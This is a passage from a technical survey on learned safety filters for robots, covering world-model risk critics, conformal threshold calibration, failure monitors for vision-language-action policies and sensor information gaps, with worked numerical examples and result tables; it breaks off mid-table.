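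In PointMaze, when the classifier used only predicted latents, 53% of runs on a set of development mazes arrived safely and 47% had violations. Deng and colleagues then added a network that maps dangerous areas in the current image and another that reads the robot's position from each predicted latent. The classifier received the part of the map around each predicted position. Safe arrivals rose to 78% and violations fell to 3%. The world model could apparently predict where the robot would go in a new maze, but its latents did not represent the walls well enough for the classifier to judge the risk.

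### Training a safety critic inside the world model

Scoring a plan of fixed length misses any danger beyond its end. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, addressed this with a latent safety filter, which trains a critic on simulated experience from the world model. People first label images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns a score $\ell(z)$ that is positive for safe latents and negative for failures. The critic $V$ then learns the worst score that the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible:

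$$V(z)=\min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[V(\hat z')\right]\right\}$$

Here $\hat z'$ is the next latent that the world model predicts for action $a$. The recursion is the same one used to compute the braking car's worst margin, except that a classifier replaces the measured distance. It suits failures that are easy to recognise but hard to describe in equations, such as a spill.

During training, each simulated run starts from a real observation and stops after 25 steps, because longer runs drift too far from the data. The critic scores latents and takes no action as input, so the filter checks a proposed action by predicting the next latent under that action and scoring it with the critic. If the score is too low, a safety policy takes over.

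In one simulated task, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one recorded failure, the critic flagged the problem at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected it at step 28, when they had fallen. The filter reduced violations from 36% to 20% of 50 runs and raised successful lifts from 64% to 80%. With an SQRL-type safety critic trained in the same world model, violations occurred in 28% of runs at one threshold. A stricter threshold reduced this to 22% but left 70% of runs unfinished.

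The same approach worked on a real robot arm picking up an open bag of sweets. With a policy that tended to lift the bag by the wrong end, the filter cut spills by 64%, which matches a drop from 11 to 4 in 15 runs. A careful policy performed as well with the filter as without it. The training data included 150 demonstrations with spills, which are easy to collect.

Handing control to a safety policy can stop the task along with the danger. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, instead look for the action closest to the proposed one that keeps enough of the available safety. Their critic $Q$ scores an action directly, and an action passes if

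$$Q(z,a)-\epsilon\ \ge\ \alpha\left(Q(z,a_{\text{safe}})-\epsilon\right)$$

where $a_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety policy's action, $\epsilon$ is a small margin for error and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. With $\alpha$ = 0.9 and no margin, an action needs a value of at least 0.72 when the safest one has 0.8. The robot can approach danger, but only gradually.

This requires a critic that ranks actions accurately long before a failure, and a critic built on an ordinary classifier does not do this. The classifier gives nearly all safe latents the same high score, so the actions get similar scores until just before a failure. Nakamura and his co-authors added a training penalty that makes the score change gradually between safe and failed examples. They also trained the critic on actions from both the task policy and the safety policy, since the filter has to evaluate both.

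On the bag-lifting task, with 60 trials per method, the unfiltered policy succeeded in 38% of trials, lifting the bag without spilling. A filter that switched to the safety policy prevented every spill but left the success rate at 38%, because the robot stalled instead. The barrier function also prevented every spill and raised success to 80%. Without the smoothing penalty, success stayed at 38%.

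The direct critic is also much faster to use. Running the world model for 10 candidate actions took 41 ms, and running it for 50 exceeded the memory of a large graphics card. The critic scored 7,600 candidates in about 10 ms. The critic requires simulation only during training, but it retains any error in the simulated experience.

These filters learn one definition of failure in advance. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user show the robot a picture of what to avoid, such as sweets lying in one corner of a table. The filter compares the current latent with the latent of that picture and counts the situation as a failure when they are too similar. Conformal calibration on held-out labelled examples sets the similarity threshold. During training, any image in the world model's data can serve as the forbidden one.

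On a simulated car, the filter's safety policy avoided the forbidden area from 92% of starting points where this was possible, compared with 91% for a filter trained on one fixed area. Raw latents measured similarity poorly. Adding a network that learned from labelled positions which differences mattered raised balanced accuracy from 0.76 to 0.94. On a real robot sweeping sweets across a table, the filter recognised a forbidden region that lay between two earlier ones, which three fixed filters all missed. The method works only for pictures similar to those in the training data, so a user couldn't forbid something entirely new.

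### Leaving the final decision to fixed rules

All these controllers use a learned score to decide whether an action is safe enough. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses the score only to rank plans. A separate shield, with no learned parts, rejects any plan that breaks fixed rules about collisions, joint limits or stopping distance. If the world model is wrong, the robot may choose a worse plan, but never one that the shield rejects. The shield still depends on a correct map of the surroundings, so the robot can hit an obstacle that its sensors miss.

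They planned a literature survey, a test of risk prediction, a test of multi-step prediction and plan ranking on recorded data, and trials of the complete controller. They completed the survey, the risk prediction test and simulated trials of the complete controller, but did not use a real robot. They also did not run the ranking test, which would have checked whether the top-ranked plan turned out better than the one the robot would otherwise have chosen.

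In Zhong and colleagues' risk prediction test, removing the action input lowered AUROC only from 0.88 to 0.84. Deng and colleagues found a much larger effect, but the two results are compatible because Zhong and colleagues compared examples from different situations. A predictor can do well on such a test by recognising dangerous situations, even if it can't rank the actions available in any one of them.

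The reported miss rates are harder to make sense of. The paper sets each threshold to catch 90% of collisions on validation data, yet reports that random scores missed 88% of collisions on the test data. At that threshold, random scores would flag about 90% of all cases and so miss only about 10% of collisions.

The simulated trials separate the effect of the ranking from that of the shield, with 600 runs for each version.

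| Version | Task success | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 54% | 18% |
| Shield only | 55% | 4% |
| Learned ranking only | 59% | 9% |
| Both | 62% | 3% |

Adding the ranking to the shield raised task success by 7 points, which is unlikely to be chance. Adding the shield to the ranking raised it by 3 points, which could easily be chance. The shield cut collisions from 9% to 3% when added to the ranking, far more than chance would explain, while adding the ranking to the shield cut them only from 4% to 3%, which is within the noise. The learned predictions mostly helped the robot finish its task, and most of the reduction in collisions came from the fixed rules.

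Ranking 16 plans took 590 ms on the robot's own computer, too slow for most control loops, while checking the shield took 14 ms. The robot therefore uses the latest ranking and checks the shield at every step.

### When the world model is wrong

A risk score can be accurate for the predicted future and still be wrong about the real one. Suppose the car 40 m from an obstacle has a world model trained only on dry roads. The model correctly predicts that full braking on a dry road will stop the car just in time. On a wet road, where the car can brake at only 6 m/s², it hits the obstacle at 12 m/s. A critic trained in this world model has the same error, because all its experience comes from dry roads. Training the classifier on predicted latents wouldn't help, since the labels also describe dry roads.

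A common way to detect a world model's errors is to train several models and treat disagreement between their predictions as a warning. But if all of them were trained on dry roads, they can predict the same wrong stopping distance on a slippery one. In *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training, yet the disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside. Another method checks whether the critic's estimates are consistent from one step to the next, but consistent estimates can still be wrong, and the car crashed with this method too.

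Cao and Bansal instead measure the error directly. After each action, their filter compares the latent that the world model predicted with the latent of the new image. The filter uses recent errors to set a radius around the next predicted latent, then compares the lowest critic value within that radius with a threshold. Suppose the predicted latent has a value of 0.30, the threshold is 0.15, and the value can fall by up to 0.2 for each unit of distance. With a radius of 0.5, the lowest value is 0.20 and the filter allows the action. If larger errors widen the radius to 1, the lowest value is 0.10 and the safety policy takes over.

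The radius comes from a high quantile of past errors, which the filter adjusts as it goes. If $\alpha$ is the share of steps on which the error may exceed the radius, the working value $\alpha_t$ changes by

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment. A lower $\alpha_t$ means a wider radius. In the experiments $\alpha$ was 0.2 and $\lambda$ was 0.05, so each excess lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and every other step raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five exceeds the radius. An upper limit on the radius reduces excessive caution, though some latents within it may still correspond to no real situation.

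Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often prediction errors exceed the radius, but it is loose for short runs. With the settings for the simulated robot arm, the bound allows larger errors on up to 47% of steps in a 100-step run, and it holds only with 95% probability. It also covers only prediction errors, not violations, and they acknowledge that their filter has no formal safety guarantee.

They tested the filter on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, in 480 runs across four methods. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the filter prevented twice as many failed throws as the best alternative. The robot replayed recorded actions, so these runs don't show whether a task policy could have carried on after an intervention. In simulation, where a policy did have to carry on, the filter caused more unfinished runs when the world model no longer matched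 the robot. The method based on disagreement had even fewer failures there, but it often left the robot stuck.

The filter can respond only after an error has occurred. On the wet road, the first 0.1 s of braking would show the error, since the car slows by 0.6 m/s instead of the predicted 0.8 m/s, but by then no action can prevent the crash. The radius also depends on the robot's recent actions. If the robot has been moving gently and the model has predicted those movements well, the radius will be small even for a sudden movement that the model predicts badly.

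A small difference between predicted and observed latents doesn't prove that the latent contains everything that matters. In a maze task, Mootz and colleagues found that a world model's latent left out an obstacle visible in the camera images. With such an omission, the two latents can match closely even as the robot drives into the obstacle.

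## Setting the risk threshold and measuring the predictor

A controller can compare an action's hazard score with a fixed limit or with the scores of the other available actions. A limit of 10% works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, while choosing between actions requires only that the scores rank them correctly. A predictor's scores can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

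The table shows invented scores for an insulin pump that gives its three doses equally often, in two equally common situations. One predictor is state-only and outputs the average hazard in each situation. The other outputs half of each dose's true hazard.

| Glucose | Dose | True hazard | State-only score | Halved score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 units | 1% | 3% | 0.5% |
| High | 1 unit | 2% | 3% | 1% |
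| High | 3 units | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| Falling | 0 units | 30% | 52% | 15% |
| Falling | 1 unit | 45% | 52% | 22.5% |
| Falling | 3 units | 80% | 52% | 40% |

Researchers most often measure ranking across situations, usually as AUROC over all cases together. The state-only predictor does well here, reaching 0.81, because it recognises falling glucose as dangerous. Even the true hazards reach only 0.88, because outcomes are still partly random. The halved scores also reach 0.88, because halving preserves the order.

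Within-state ranking compares only the doses available in the same situation. The state-only predictor drops to 0.5 on this measure, while the halved predictor averages 0.71. The state-only predictor gives all three doses the same score, so a pump that picks the lowest-scoring dose may give 3 units to a patient with falling glucose, at an 80% hazard.

A predictor is calibrated if about 10% of the actions it rates at 10% lead to a violation, and the same holds for its other ratings. The state-only predictor is perfectly calibrated, since 52% of the doses it rates at 52% cause low glucose. The halved predictor is not calibrated, so with a limit of 25% it would let the pump give 1 unit to a patient with falling glucose, although the true hazard is 45%.

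The measure of closed-loop safety is the rate of violations when the controller acts on the scores. Even perfect scores don't guarantee a low rate. When glucose is falling, for example, every dose in the table carries a hazard of at least 30%, because the patient needs sugar and the pump can't give it.

A trained network can also rank cases well but be poorly calibrated. Zhong and colleagues trained their collision predictor with and without a term that rewards calibration. Without the term, AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.87, but expected calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.14. This error is the average gap between predicted and actual collision rates among cases with similar scores. Temperature scaling, a common fix, uses held-out examples to fit one rescaling for all scores. It can fix calibration but not ranking, because it keeps the scores in the same order.

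Within-state ranking is the hardest of these properties to measure from records, because it requires the outcomes of several actions taken from the same state. A simulator can produce these outcomes by restarting from a saved state, as in the tests by Deng and colleagues, but a patient's record shows only the outcome of the dose that was given.

### Measures for rare violations

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor measure when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 proposed actions are hazardous. A predictor that never flags an action is 99% accurate. One that flags 90 of the hazardous actions and 5% of the safe ones is far more useful, but only 95% accurate.

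The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Let $F$ be the prediction, $Y$ be 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and $\eta(F)$ be the actual violation rate among cases with that prediction. The score then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(F-Y)^2\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[(F-\eta(F))^2\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\eta(F)(1-\eta(F))\right]$$

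The first part is the calibration error. The second is small when the predictor separates cases that nearly always end in a violation from cases that almost never do. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* that a predictor can be perfectly calibrated while predicting the average violation rate for every case. In the pump example, this constant prediction has a Brier score of 0.199, compared with 0.117 for the true hazards.

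The state-only predictor has a better Brier score than the halved one (0.139 versus 0.156), even though it can't be used to choose a dose. The Brier score is also hard to interpret on its own when violations are rare. If 1% of cases end in a violation, the constant predictor, which always predicts 1%, scores 0.0099, which looks excellent.

For a controller that refuses actions, recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is a more direct measure. The tester sets the threshold so that the predictor flags, say, 5% of safe actions, then measures the share of hazards it catches. The false-alarm rate must be fixed because any predictor can reach 100% recall by flagging everything. The share of alarms that are correct also matters. The predictor that caught 90 of 100 hazards also flagged 495 safe actions, so only about 15% of its alarms were correct.

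### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold that limits how often the controller accepts a hazardous action, even if the scores aren't accurate probabilities. Mootz and colleagues use the following version.

1. Fix the predictor, then collect $n$ hazards that played no part in its training.
2. Score these hazards and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
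3. Choose the largest acceptable miss rate, $\delta$, and calculate $k=\lfloor\delta(n+1)\rfloor$, which means rounding down to a whole number.
4. Use the $k$-th smallest score as the threshold, and refuse any action that scores at or above it.

With 50 hazards and a miss rate of 12%, $\delta(n+1)$ is 6.12, so $k$ is 6 and the threshold is the sixth-lowest score. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) used these numbers for a robot that pours rice.

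This works because a new hazard from the same source as the 50 recorded ones is equally likely to take any of the 51 places when all the scores are ranked together. The controller accepts it only if its score is among the lowest six, which has a probability of 6/51, or 11.8%. More exactly, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they arrived carries no information.

A miss rate of 5% requires at least 19 hazards. With exactly 19, the threshold is the lowest of their scores. With 18, $k$ is 0 and the only valid threshold refuses every action. A miss rate of 1% requires at least 99 hazards, and 0.1% requires 999. Each hazard is a real or simulated violation, so the data for strict limits is hard to collect.

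The guarantee holds for any predictor, but the predictor's quality determines how many safe actions the controller refuses. If the scores were random, a 5% miss rate would mean refusing about 95% of safe actions along with 95% of unsafe ones.

Mootz and colleagues measured how often filters blocked safe actions in a simulated maze, where a ball had to avoid the walls and a randomly placed block. They calibrated the threshold on 598 hazards, one per episode because hazards from the same episode resemble each other. For a 2% miss rate, the threshold was the 11th-lowest score among these hazards. They compared a classifier that used a world model's latent with one that used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. The table gives the share of safe actions that each filter blocked.

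| Allowed miss rate | World model's latent | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |
| 1% | 40% | 21% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 5% | 20% | 11% |
| 20% | 4% | 4% |

When set to accept 2% of hazards, the two filters accepted 1.8% and 2.1% of new hazards. The filter with the separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the other.

### What the guarantee does not cover

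The bound applies to the average miss rate over all hazards, so the rate can be much higher for one kind. The filter on the world model's latent accepted 1.8% of hazards overall but 15.3% of those that existed only because of the block. Collisions with walls were more common and easier to detect, so they kept the average down. A patient or driver who often faces hazards that are hard to detect gets much less protection than the average suggests.

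It is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 50 hazards and $k=6$, about one calibration set in twenty gives a threshold with a true miss rate above 20%, although the average is below 12%. A larger set reduces this variation. With 598 hazards and $k=11$, the standard deviation of the true miss rate is about half a percentage point.

Nor does the bound apply to a whole episode. If a controller receives 100 hazardous proposals and accepts each independently with probability 5%, the chance that at least one gets through is

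$$1-0.95^{100}=99.4\%$$

Keeping that chance to 5% would require a miss rate of about 0.05% per proposal, which takes about 1,950 recorded hazards. The threshold can instead be calibrated on episodes, using the lowest hazard score from each one. Nineteen such episodes are enough to keep the chance that any hazard in a new hazardous episode gets through to 5% or less, as long as new episodes resemble the old ones. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) also counts by trajectory, with a threshold that limits the share of unsafe flights for which the pilot gets no warning in time.

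The miss rate is also easy to confuse with the risk of an accepted action, which depends on how often the policy proposes hazardous actions. Suppose a filter accepts 5% of hazardous actions, which is its miss rate, and 80% of safe ones. If 1% of proposed actions are hazardous, about 0.06% of accepted actions are hazardous. If half of proposed actions are hazardous, about 6% of accepted actions are, even though the miss rate is still 5%.

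Many robot monitors calibrate on successful runs, which bounds false alarms but not missed failures. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) set their threshold this way in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, bound both errors. They look for a threshold that meets a false-alarm target and also catches a chosen share of failures before they happen, though sometimes no such threshold exists. Their guarantee holds with a chosen probability over calibration sets, which is stronger than a guarantee that holds only on average over them.

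### How acting on the scores changes the error rate

A filter's guarantee depends on new hazards resembling the recorded ones, but the filter affects which hazards arise. Suppose 90% of the recorded hazards are obvious, and the filter accepts 1% of these. The other 10% are subtle, and it accepts 41% of them. The overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%. If the policy then learns to avoid the obvious hazards, and half of its remaining hazardous proposals are subtle, the miss rate rises to 21% even though the predictor and threshold are unchanged.

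*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) acknowledges this problem. Its calibration data come from one pattern of switching between the task policy and the safe policy, but the finished controller may switch differently. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and left extending this to a planner's own proposals for future work.

Podolinsky and colleagues measured how much a change of task matters. When new runs came from familiar tasks, their method met both of its targets every time it found a valid threshold. On unfamiliar tasks, it met the false-alarm target in only 40 to 86% of such cases, depending on the setting. This was a large improvement over competing methods, which met it in 0 to 21%, but still too unreliable to offer much of a guarantee.

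One response is to keep adjusting the threshold during use. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) does this by comparing the learned safety value before and after each step, and it bounds the average error rate over time. However, the bound covers only actions that the learned value function rates as unsafe, so it excludes any danger the function fails to detect.

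Choosing the action with the lowest predicted risk creates a separate error, even when nothing about the situation has changed. Suppose 20 actions all have a true hazard of 20%, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Each estimate is right on average, but the lowest of 20 such errors averages −1.87 standard deviations. The chosen action therefore has an expected predicted hazard of

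$$20\%-1.87\times5\%\approx 11\%$$

and a true hazard of 20%. The controller has selected the action with the luckiest error.

A threshold doesn't remove this effect. With a limit of 10%, each of the 20 actions has a 2.3% chance of passing by mistake, but the chance that at least one passes is 37%. The effect grows with the number of candidates. After an alarm, the controller built by Deng and colleagues evaluates 385 plans, and with independent errors of this size, at least one bad plan would almost certainly pass. The effect is smaller in practice because similar plans tend to have similar errors, but the bias is in the same direction.

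The most direct remedy is to calibrate the whole procedure. The tester runs the full search many times, keeps the hazardous actions that the search selects, and sets the threshold from their scores. Another option is to score the chosen action again with a separately trained predictor. If the second predictor's errors are independent of the first's, its estimate for that action averages 20%, the true value. Independence is unlikely, however, when both predictors learn from the same data.

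### Monitors that score an ongoing attempt

Much recent work on calibration concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. While the robot carries out its task, a monitor estimates whether the attempt will succeed. The success label is available only at the end, so the monitor is usually trained to predict the final outcome at every step.

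Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use temporal-difference calibration instead. Let $f(H_t)$ be the predicted chance of success given the history up to step $t$, and let $y$ be 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training reduces

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left(f(H_t)-f(H_{t+1})\right)^2+\left(f(H_T)-y\right)^2$$

Training moves each estimate towards the next one, and only the last towards the outcome. A safety critic's recursion works the same way, but it predicts safety instead of task success. The paper proves that the estimate with the lowest expected Brier score is the policy's value function, so methods for learning value functions can also produce calibrated predictions.

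The table compares the two ways of training the same type of recurrent network by their results on tasks the network had not seen. Results with a robot named in brackets come from that real robot, and the others come from simulation.

| Robot policy | Brier score, final outcome | Brier score, temporal difference | AUROC, final outcome | AUROC, temporal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
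| OpenVLA (WidowX) | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| UniVLA | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| π0-FAST | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| π0-FAST (Franka) | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| π0 | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

Temporal-difference training improved the Brier score in five of the six cases, but it clearly improved AUROC in only two. A constant prediction of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 on any data. On the Franka arm dataset, where half of the attempts failed, the predictor trained on the final outcome scored worse than this. The predictors also transferred badly between robots. One trained on simulated OpenVLA tasks had a Brier score of 0.413 on the WidowX arm, also worse than the constant prediction.

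*VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) reports how well such a monitor predicts failure as an attempt proceeds. In 1,400 simulated attempts with changes to the lighting, camera, layout or other conditions, OpenVLA failed 649 times. The monitor uses the type of change, statistics on the commands so far and the policy's internal activity. Its AUROC rose from 0.69 after 10 actions to 0.77 after 30 and 0.85 after 60. Using only the type of change gave an AUROC of 0.67 after 60 actions, so part of the monitor's performance comes from recognising difficult conditions.

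How often the monitor can raise an alarm matters as much as its AUROC. A single check after 60 actions caught 70.7% of failures, with false alarms on 12.5% of successful attempts. Counting any alarm up to that point caught 83.5% of failures but raised false alarms on 50.7% of successful attempts. A robot that stops at the first alarm would have the higher false-alarm rate, so reporting only the single check would understate how often it stops unnecessarily.

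This kind of monitor can't choose between actions because it scores the attempt so far, including commands the robot has already carried out. After 60 actions, one more command barely changes the averages the monitor uses. The model also adds up its inputs, so it would rank alternative next commands by their size and their difference from the previous command, whatever the camera shows.

*WAtcher* (2026) can compare candidate action sequences because it simulates each one, by generating future images, and scores it before the robot executes it.

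Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also used their monitor to choose actions. At each step, they sampled ten actions from OpenVLA, simulated one step of each and picked the one with the highest predicted success. On three unfamiliar tasks, the success rate rose by 13 percentage points to 55%, compared with 50% for a predictor trained on final outcomes. The gain over the original policy is encouraging, but the method used an exact simulator of the robot's surroundings. The experiment also measured task success, so it doesn't show that the chosen actions were safer.

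### What a closed-loop test must report

Better predictions don't necessarily lead to better control. In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) trained OpenVLA to be more confident in successful attempts than in failed ones. The AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.45 to 0.73, but the robot's success rate went from 58% to 55%. That drop is small enough to be due to chance, but the success rate did not improve with the ranking. Only a test in which the controller acts on the scores can measure their effect on control.

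Such a test has to report both violations and task success. Mootz and colleagues ran the same planner with different filters, all calibrated to a 2% miss rate. Goal and stop rates are out of the 109 runs with a reachable goal, and collision rates are out of all 150 runs.

| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped short | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| World model's latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
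| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |
| True state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

Collision rates alone can be misleading. The filter on the world model's latent had a collision rate of 4%, against 7% for the one with the separate encoder, but it stopped the planner in most runs. Zhong and colleagues found something similar when their robot picked randomly among the plans that passed the fixed safety rules. It collided in 7% of runs, compared with 9% for learned ranking without those rules, but it completed only 31% of its tasks and got stuck in 22%.

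A test should report refusals and interventions separately. The refusal rate for safe actions measures how much freedom the filter removes, while the intervention rate measures how often the fallback or a person takes control. In the maze, even the filter that used the true state braked at least once in half of the runs, so an intervention doesn't always mean the predictor was wrong. A test also needs enough runs to bound the violation rate, since zero violations in 150 runs still gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 2%.

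The report should give the latency of the slowest decisions as well as the average. The car that brakes 40 m from an obstacle at 25 m/s has 0.9 m to spare, which it covers in less than 40 ms. In the PointMaze task of Deng and colleagues, skipping unnecessary searches reduced the average decision time, but the slowest 1% of decisions took at least 205 ms, up from 179 ms when the controller searched at every step. The car would travel about 5 m in 205 ms.

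An evaluation should also report violations during training, since a controller that never crashes in the final test may have crashed thousands of times while learning. The total should include violations caused deliberately to collect examples of hazards for training or calibration.

Finally, the test should include conditions that differ from the training data. Deng and colleagues changed the brightness and colour of their camera images and, in another test, halved the resolution. Their controller still arrived safely more often than the original policy in five of six comparisons. The exception was moving between two rooms at half resolution, where the safe arrival rate was 56.5% with the risk check and 62.0% without it. The doorway was blurred, and the controller kept falling back to cautious actions instead of going through.

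## When the observations do not reveal the danger

A calibrated threshold limits how often a controller accepts a hazardous action but can't supply information the sensors never collected. Kim and colleagues describe two resulting failures in controllers that rely on a learned world model. In an estimation gap, the sensors do not show whether the system is unsafe now. In a prediction gap, the observations make a failure easy to see once it happens but do not reliably indicate it beforehand.

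The insulin pump has a prediction gap. Its sensor will detect low glucose when it occurs, but the pump can't detect the meal that largely determines whether 3 units of insulin will cause low glucose. If the sensor read 30 mg/dL too high, the pump would have an estimation gap as well, because a patient at 65 mg/dL would appear to be at 95.

### Measuring what a sensor reveals

To detect an estimation gap, Kim and colleagues estimate how much of the uncertainty about safety an observation removes. Let $Y$ be the label, safe or unsafe, and let $X$ be the observation. Entropy, written $H$, expresses uncertainty in bits. The score is

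$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)}=1-\frac{H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

where $I$ is the mutual information and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains after the observation. If half of all pans are too hot, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A sensor that gives the right answer 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits, so it scores 0.53. A sensor that is right only half the time scores 0.

To estimate the remaining uncertainty, they train a simple classifier on the encoder's output and measure its logarithmic loss on new data. In an experiment with hot wax, a colour camera scored 0.22 and a thermal camera 0.80. The classification accuracies were much closer, at 87% and 97%, because most of the examples were safe.

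The score covers only the present. In an experiment with rice, the colour camera scored 0.96 because spilled rice is easy to see, even though the camera couldn't show whether a closed bottle was full. To find prediction gaps, Kim and colleagues run the world model 16 steps ahead without new observations and check whether it forecasts the right label.

### Wax on a hotplate

In the wax experiment, a robot arm held a pan over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72 °C. The task policy left the pan on the heat, so safety depended entirely on the filter and its learned fallback policy. Kim and colleagues tested three filters in 20 trials each. The temperatures below were converted from thermal image brightness.

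| Camera input | Training target | Lifted the pan | Temperature at intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 15% | 69 ± 6 °C |
| Colour and thermal | Colour and thermal | 100% | 71 ± 1.5 °C |
| Colour | Colour and thermal | 100% | 67 ± 4 °C |

The ordinary colour-only filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of its 20 trials. A stricter threshold would probably not have helped much, because on average the filter already intervened below the limit, but its fallback policy then left the pan on the hotplate.

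False alarms in the world model's forecasts may explain this. The colour-only model wrongly predicted overheating in about 17% of safe cases, compared with less than 1% for the model with both cameras. In one recorded lift, the colour-only model predicted that lifting the pan would overheat the wax. If a model rates lifting as no safer than waiting, a fallback policy trained in it can't learn to lift. The two models missed about the same share of real violations, so measuring only missed violations would not have revealed the problem.

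Kim and colleagues reproduced the failure in a simulation of a vehicle that heats up inside a hot zone. The colour image shows the damage only after the vehicle leaves. With colour images alone, the fallback policy learned to stop inside the zone, where the vehicle overheats but shows no damage. With thermal images, it learned to accelerate out.

The last row of the table shows a cheaper alternative to putting a thermal camera on every robot. The filter still receives only colour images, but its world model also reconstructs the matching thermal images during training. This restored lifting to 100%, although with 20 trials the 95% confidence interval extends down to 80%.

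The extra training did not enable the model to detect the temperature. Its mutual-information score was only 0.15, and its filter intervened earlier and at much more variable temperatures than the filter with both cameras. The training did raise the F1 score of the model's forecasts, which combines precision and recall, from 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.99 for the model with both cameras. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger, but not how to estimate the wax's temperature. For this task, a fixed rule to lift the pan after any alarm could have solved the same part of the problem.

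### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the rice experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either full or empty, and spilling more than five grains counted as a violation. One world model used only a colour camera, while the other also used a touch sensor on the gripper. The bottle was empty in half of the 650 training runs.

Before calibration, the colour-only model greatly underestimated the chance of a spill. In 50 trials with a full bottle, it gave a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. The model with touch did so once. Missing information probably doesn't explain all of this error. If half of the bottles are full and a steep tilt always empties a full one, a model that cannot tell which bottles are full should still predict a 50% chance of a spill for that tilt.

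Kim and colleagues then set each threshold by conformal calibration, allowing about 12% of spills through. This meant refusing any action with a predicted risk of at least 2% under the colour-only model, or 24% under the model with touch. Each filter let a full bottle pour in 14% of 50 trials. With an empty bottle, the colour-only filter allowed 18% of the harmless pours, and the filter with touch 60%.

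The colour-only filter treated full and empty bottles almost alike, since the difference between 14% and 18% is well within chance. It prevented spills by refusing nearly every pour. The average forecast scores barely reflected this, with an F1 of 0.988 for colour alone and 0.991 with touch, because most test cases were easy for both models. The gap was clear only in the few cases where their forecasts differed, in which the model with touch was right 75% of the time.

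### Backup policies and recoverable states

The encoder can also lose information from the sensors when it compresses an observation into a latent. Mootz and colleagues studied this loss in their maze task with the randomly placed block.

Their definition of a hazard depends on the backup policy, which takes over when the filter refuses an action. The recoverable set contains the states from which the backup can keep the system safe, and an action is a hazard if it takes the system out of that set. For the car travelling at 25 m/s, the set includes a distance of 40 m from the obstacle but not 37.5 m.

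If the backup starts from a recoverable state, every state it passes through is also recoverable, because the system can still finish the same safe stop. Refusing an action therefore never takes the system out of the set of recoverable states. The system can leave that set only if the filter accepts a hazardous action, so limiting such acceptances also limits the chance of leaving at each step.

This argument assumes that the motion contains no randomness and that the backup can work from the available observations. In the maze, the backup brakes the ball, which requires knowing the ball's speed but not the block's position. The ball came to rest without a later collision in all 2,500 runs that Mootz and colleagues checked. Stopping would be a poor backup for the wax because the pan would stay on the heat.

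### When safe and unsafe states share a latent

Suppose a push would drive the ball into the block in one scene but is safe in another, where the block is elsewhere. If the encoder gives both scenes the same latent, any filter that uses only the latent and the action must either allow the push in both or reject it in both, so it will be wrong in one of them. Giving the filter a larger network or a different threshold can't fix this.

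Mootz and colleagues built 600 such pairs of scenes, identical except for the block's position. The ordinary world model gave the two scenes in each pair almost exactly the same latent. Its filter rejected the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. It therefore rejected 484 safe pushes and accepted 116 hazardous ones.

In ordinary data, two latents almost never match exactly, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe examples whose cell also contains a hazardous example.

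| Cell | Safe examples | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 15 | 8 |
| D | 5 | 10 |

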